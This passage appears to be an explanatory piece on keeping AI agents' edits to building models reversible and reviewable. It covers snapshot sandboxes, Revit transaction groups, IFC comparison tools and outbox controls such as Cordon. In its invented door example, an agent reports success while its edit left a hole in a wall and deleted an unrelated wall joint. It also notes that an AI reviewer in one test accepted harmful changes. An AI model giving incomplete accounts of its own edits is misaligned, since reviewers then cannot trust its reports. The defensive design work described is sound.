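Restoring only the files can leave a running program with data in memory that no longer matches them. Suppose a Python process has loaded a building model and deleted a door. If the sandbox restores the file but not the process, the model in memory still lacks the door, and the next save removes the door from the file again. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du et al., 2026) describes a sandbox that restores files and memory together.

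DeltaBox is fast because it saves only what has changed since the last snapshot. In tests on code repair, an average step changed about 0.005% of the file data and 12.2% of the process's memory. Taking a snapshot took 10.83 ms, which fits within the wait for the language model's reply, and restoring one took 1.86 ms on average. E2B, an existing sandbox, took 1,072 ms and 425 ms respectively in the same tests. DeltaBox is fast enough for software to take a snapshot after every step, but it restores only the files in the task's own folder.

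Software also needs a rule for when to roll back. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a sandbox that copies the project folder before a risky command and restores the copy if the command returns an error code. Yan reports that rollback succeeded in all 20 attempts with commands that failed.

If the command finishes normally, the sandbox keeps the changes and deletes the snapshot it took beforehand. The clinic's wall edit finishes normally, so this sandbox would keep the wrong room shapes and delete the earlier snapshot. Yan puts the extra running time at 14.5%, but the reported times rose by 39%, from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds. Most of the increase came from copying a 250 MB folder, so a larger project would take longer.

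### Provisional edits in Revit

Revit allows only one open transaction per document, but code can run several in a row inside a transaction group. Rolling back the group undoes every transaction committed inside it (Autodesk, *TransactionGroup.RollBack Method*). If the code keeps the changes, it can merge them into a single undo step (Autodesk, *TransactionGroup.Assimilate Method*). An add-in could therefore move the clinic's wall, measure both rooms, and roll back the group if the treatment room fell below 19 m².

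Bimwright uses such a group for its batches of commands. Its separate tool for deleting elements is labeled "not MCP-undoable", which suggests that the agent cannot reverse a deletion through the server. The designer may still be able to reverse it with Ctrl+Z. But undo works backward from the latest change, so if the designer has worked for another hour since the deletion, reversing it also removes that hour's work.

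A detached copy suits a longer trial. Autodesk's *Open a Workshared Project Independent of the Central Model* explains that users can edit every element in such a copy but cannot save the changes back to the central model. Autodesk's cloud automation service also opens a shared model file this way, as JohnOnSoftware (2020) described on Autodesk's developer site.

Editing a copy protects colleagues while the agent works, but somebody has to repeat each accepted edit in the live model, by hand or by running the same code there. If the live model has changed since the copy was made, the code may produce a different result from the one the designer approved.

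### Lost replies and outdated models

If a reply from Revit is lost, the agent cannot tell whether Revit committed its edit. Kuklev's KIR software records such an edit as "unconfirmed", and the agent must check the model before trying again. It must not repeat a committed edit. It can safely repeat a query, an edit that never started, or one that Revit rolled back. Of KIR's 31 possible outcomes, the agent must not retry after 13, must check first after 4, and may retry after 14.

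KIR makes the check easier by marking each new element with the program and operation that created it. If the agent asked for a door and lost the reply, it can look for a door with that mark. Moving a wall creates no new element, so the agent would have to compare the wall's current position with its position before the edit. The connector between KIR and Revit also keeps a log of requests. If a request arrives again with the same ID number, the connector does not rerun the edit and instead returns the first result or a notice that the outcome is still unknown.

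KIR also guards against edits based on an outdated version. It keeps the agent's program for the building in a store, and each commit must specify the version it started from. If another agent has committed since, KIR rejects the commit and reports the current version. In Kuklev's test, it rejected an outdated commit and left the store unchanged. When an agent submits its work as a proposal, KIR can combine it with newer changes that do not overlap, and otherwise reports a conflict.

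The store does not record changes that colleagues make by hand in Revit, so just before writing to Revit, KIR's code checks that it has the right document and that each existing element it refers to is still there. In the earlier example, a colleague added a door to a partition after the agent had decided to delete the partition. The check would not save that door, because the partition still exists and the check therefore passes.

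The document check compares the title, path and project identifier. A detached copy has a different title and no path, so KIR would block a program prepared for the copy from running on the central model. The agent would have to prepare the program again from the current model, which is safer than rerunning the old one.

### One deleted door

In an invented example, a designer asks an agent to remove the door between the clinic's corridor and its store room and close up the wall. The agent works on a copy of the IFC file. Its code runs without an error, and the agent reports that the door is gone. A comparison program then reads the original and the copy.

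| Object or link | Result in the copy | Reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Door D14 | Removed | Requested |
| Links from D14 to its storey, type and properties | Removed | Expected |
| Link between D14 and opening O14 | Removed | Expected |
| Opening O14 in wall W7 | Unchanged, but now empty | Wrong: the wall still has a hole |
| Joint between walls W21 and W22 | Removed | Wrong: these walls are two rooms away |

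Only the request to close up the wall shows the reviewer that the empty opening is a mistake.

The lost joint is unrelated to the door. Perhaps the agent's code included a clean-up step that removed connection records wrongly identified as duplicates. Neither wall has changed, so comparing only objects would miss the loss. This is why the preservation check by Zhang and colleagues also covers links.

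The reviewer rejects the copy. The agent returns to the snapshot from before the edit, deletes both the door and its opening, and leaves out the clean-up step. This time the comparison lists only the door, the opening and their links. Before the copy replaces the live file, the software checks that nobody has changed the live file since the agent copied it. If somebody has, the agent repeats the edit on a fresh copy and the reviewer checks it again.

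A useful comparison has to give the old and new values for each changed object, name both ends of each added or removed link, and list unchanged objects that depend on a changed one. After the agent moved the clinic's wall, the two rooms would not appear in any list of changes, because the agent had not changed them. Kuklev includes such affected objects when comparing two versions of a KIR program. In one test, the comparison listed one changed element, a door, and four affected ones.

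The comparison should also list what the program could not check. For example, if the file has no space boundaries, the reviewer needs to know that the program may have missed the rooms beside a moved wall.

### What existing comparison tools would show

Two free tools for comparing IFC files would probably report only the deleted door. IfcOpenShell's *IfcDiff* describes a tool that sorts elements into added, deleted and changed. By default it compares their shapes and attributes, such as names. It can optionally compare types, properties, storeys, assemblies and classifications. Neither these options nor the features listed on the tool's download page, PyPI's *IfcDiff*, include links between doors and openings or joints between walls.

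IfcDiff would miss a changed fire rating unless the user asked it to compare properties. Its default comparison used to cover only geometry, but the IfcOpenShell project broadened it after finding that it silently missed edits such as a new name.

The other tool, described in PyPI's *BIM Diff*, compares openings as part of their wall's shape rather than listing them as separate elements. In the example, neither the opening nor the wall's shape has changed. The tool also compares some links, but not wall joints.

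BIM Diff also rates the severity of a revision by the share of elements that changed, and anything below 5% counts as low. In a model with 2,847 elements, the size in its sample report, losing one fire rating or removing 100 doors would count as low.

Both tools match elements by their identifiers, as does the comparison function in Archicad, a building design program. Archicad's maker, Graphisoft, warns that if two files have no identifiers in common, every element counts as new or deleted. Likewise, if an agent redraws a door instead of editing it, the comparison lists one deleted door and one new one, and the reviewer has to work out that they are meant to be the same door.

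### Too many changes to read

A reviewer can check the five rows in the example within a minute, but comparisons of real files can be far longer. Some programs rewrite data whenever they export a model. According to PyPI, Archicad updates a renovation property on every element at each save. Filtering out these changes typically removes 30–60% of the elements marked as modified. Comparing the files as plain text can show even more irrelevant differences, because a new export may number the lines differently.

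If a comparison has 2,000 entries and the reviewer spends five seconds on each, reading it takes almost three hours. The lost wall joint would be just one of those entries, and few people would still be reading carefully when they reached it.

Filtering a comparison report shortens it but can hide real errors. BIM Diff's filter removes some automatically calculated quantities, including net volume and footprint area. If an edit introduced an error in one of these quantities, the filtered report could omit it.

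Sorting the list by what the request should affect would be safer. Software could apply the rule from the benchmark's preservation check and put every change outside the expected objects and links at the top. In the door example, only the lost joint would be at the top. The empty opening would come next, because the request should have affected it but it had not changed.

A designer can also tell quickly from the number of changes that an edit may be wrong. For the slab deletion in the hotel model, the list would have had 679 entries, and a designer could have rejected the edit without reading them all.

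The tests described so far offer little evidence of how well people review changes. Even with lists of changes, the practitioner who worked with Zhang and colleagues could not judge nine of the 30 edits. In the YoloFS test, Claude was in effect the reviewer. It saw the changes, in projects of only 10 to 41 lines of code, and still accepted three harmful results because they looked like part of the task. A designer could make the same mistake with the empty opening.

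A better test would hide known errors, such as the lost joint, among ordinary edits and count how many of the errors designers catch. It should also vary the number of changes in the comparison, because a method that works for five may fail for 500.

### When rollback comes too late

A snapshot is most useful before anyone else has built on the edit. Autodesk's *Revit cannot synchronize this file with central model* (2023) explains that a team that rolls back a central Revit model loses all later versions in the backup folder. The team also loses the record of who had which elements checked out, and colleagues' existing local copies can no longer synchronise. Autodesk describes this as expected behaviour.

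Suppose six people have worked on the clinic for two days since the agent moved the wall. Restoring the old version to correct two rooms could discard up to 12 person-days of work. Correcting the rooms by hand might take minutes, but someone would still have to find everything based on the wrong areas, such as the carpet order. Comparing the snapshots from just before and just after the agent's edit would help by showing exactly what the agent changed.

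Rollback also cannot recall a floor plan sent to an outside service or a drawing issued to a contractor. Dong and colleagues note that DeltaBox does not undo actions on other systems, such as writing to a remote database. For such cases, Yan proposes compensating actions by the software, such as cancelling a cloud server that an agent had rented. For an issued drawing, the firm would have to send a correction and make sure everyone on site stopped using the old sheet.

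It is safer to hold back outgoing messages and other external actions until somebody has checked the work. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps them in an outbox until software has checked the whole task. Cordon tracks which earlier results went into each message, so it can stop a summary of a confidential file even if the summary repeats none of the original wording.

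Cordon stopped the violation before it took effect in all 45 risky workflows, each of which broke a policy when run without protection. The researchers' versions of existing defences stopped 14. Cordon cannot take back a message once it has released it. A design office could treat synchronising the model and issuing drawings the same way, allowing neither until a reviewer has accepted the comparison.
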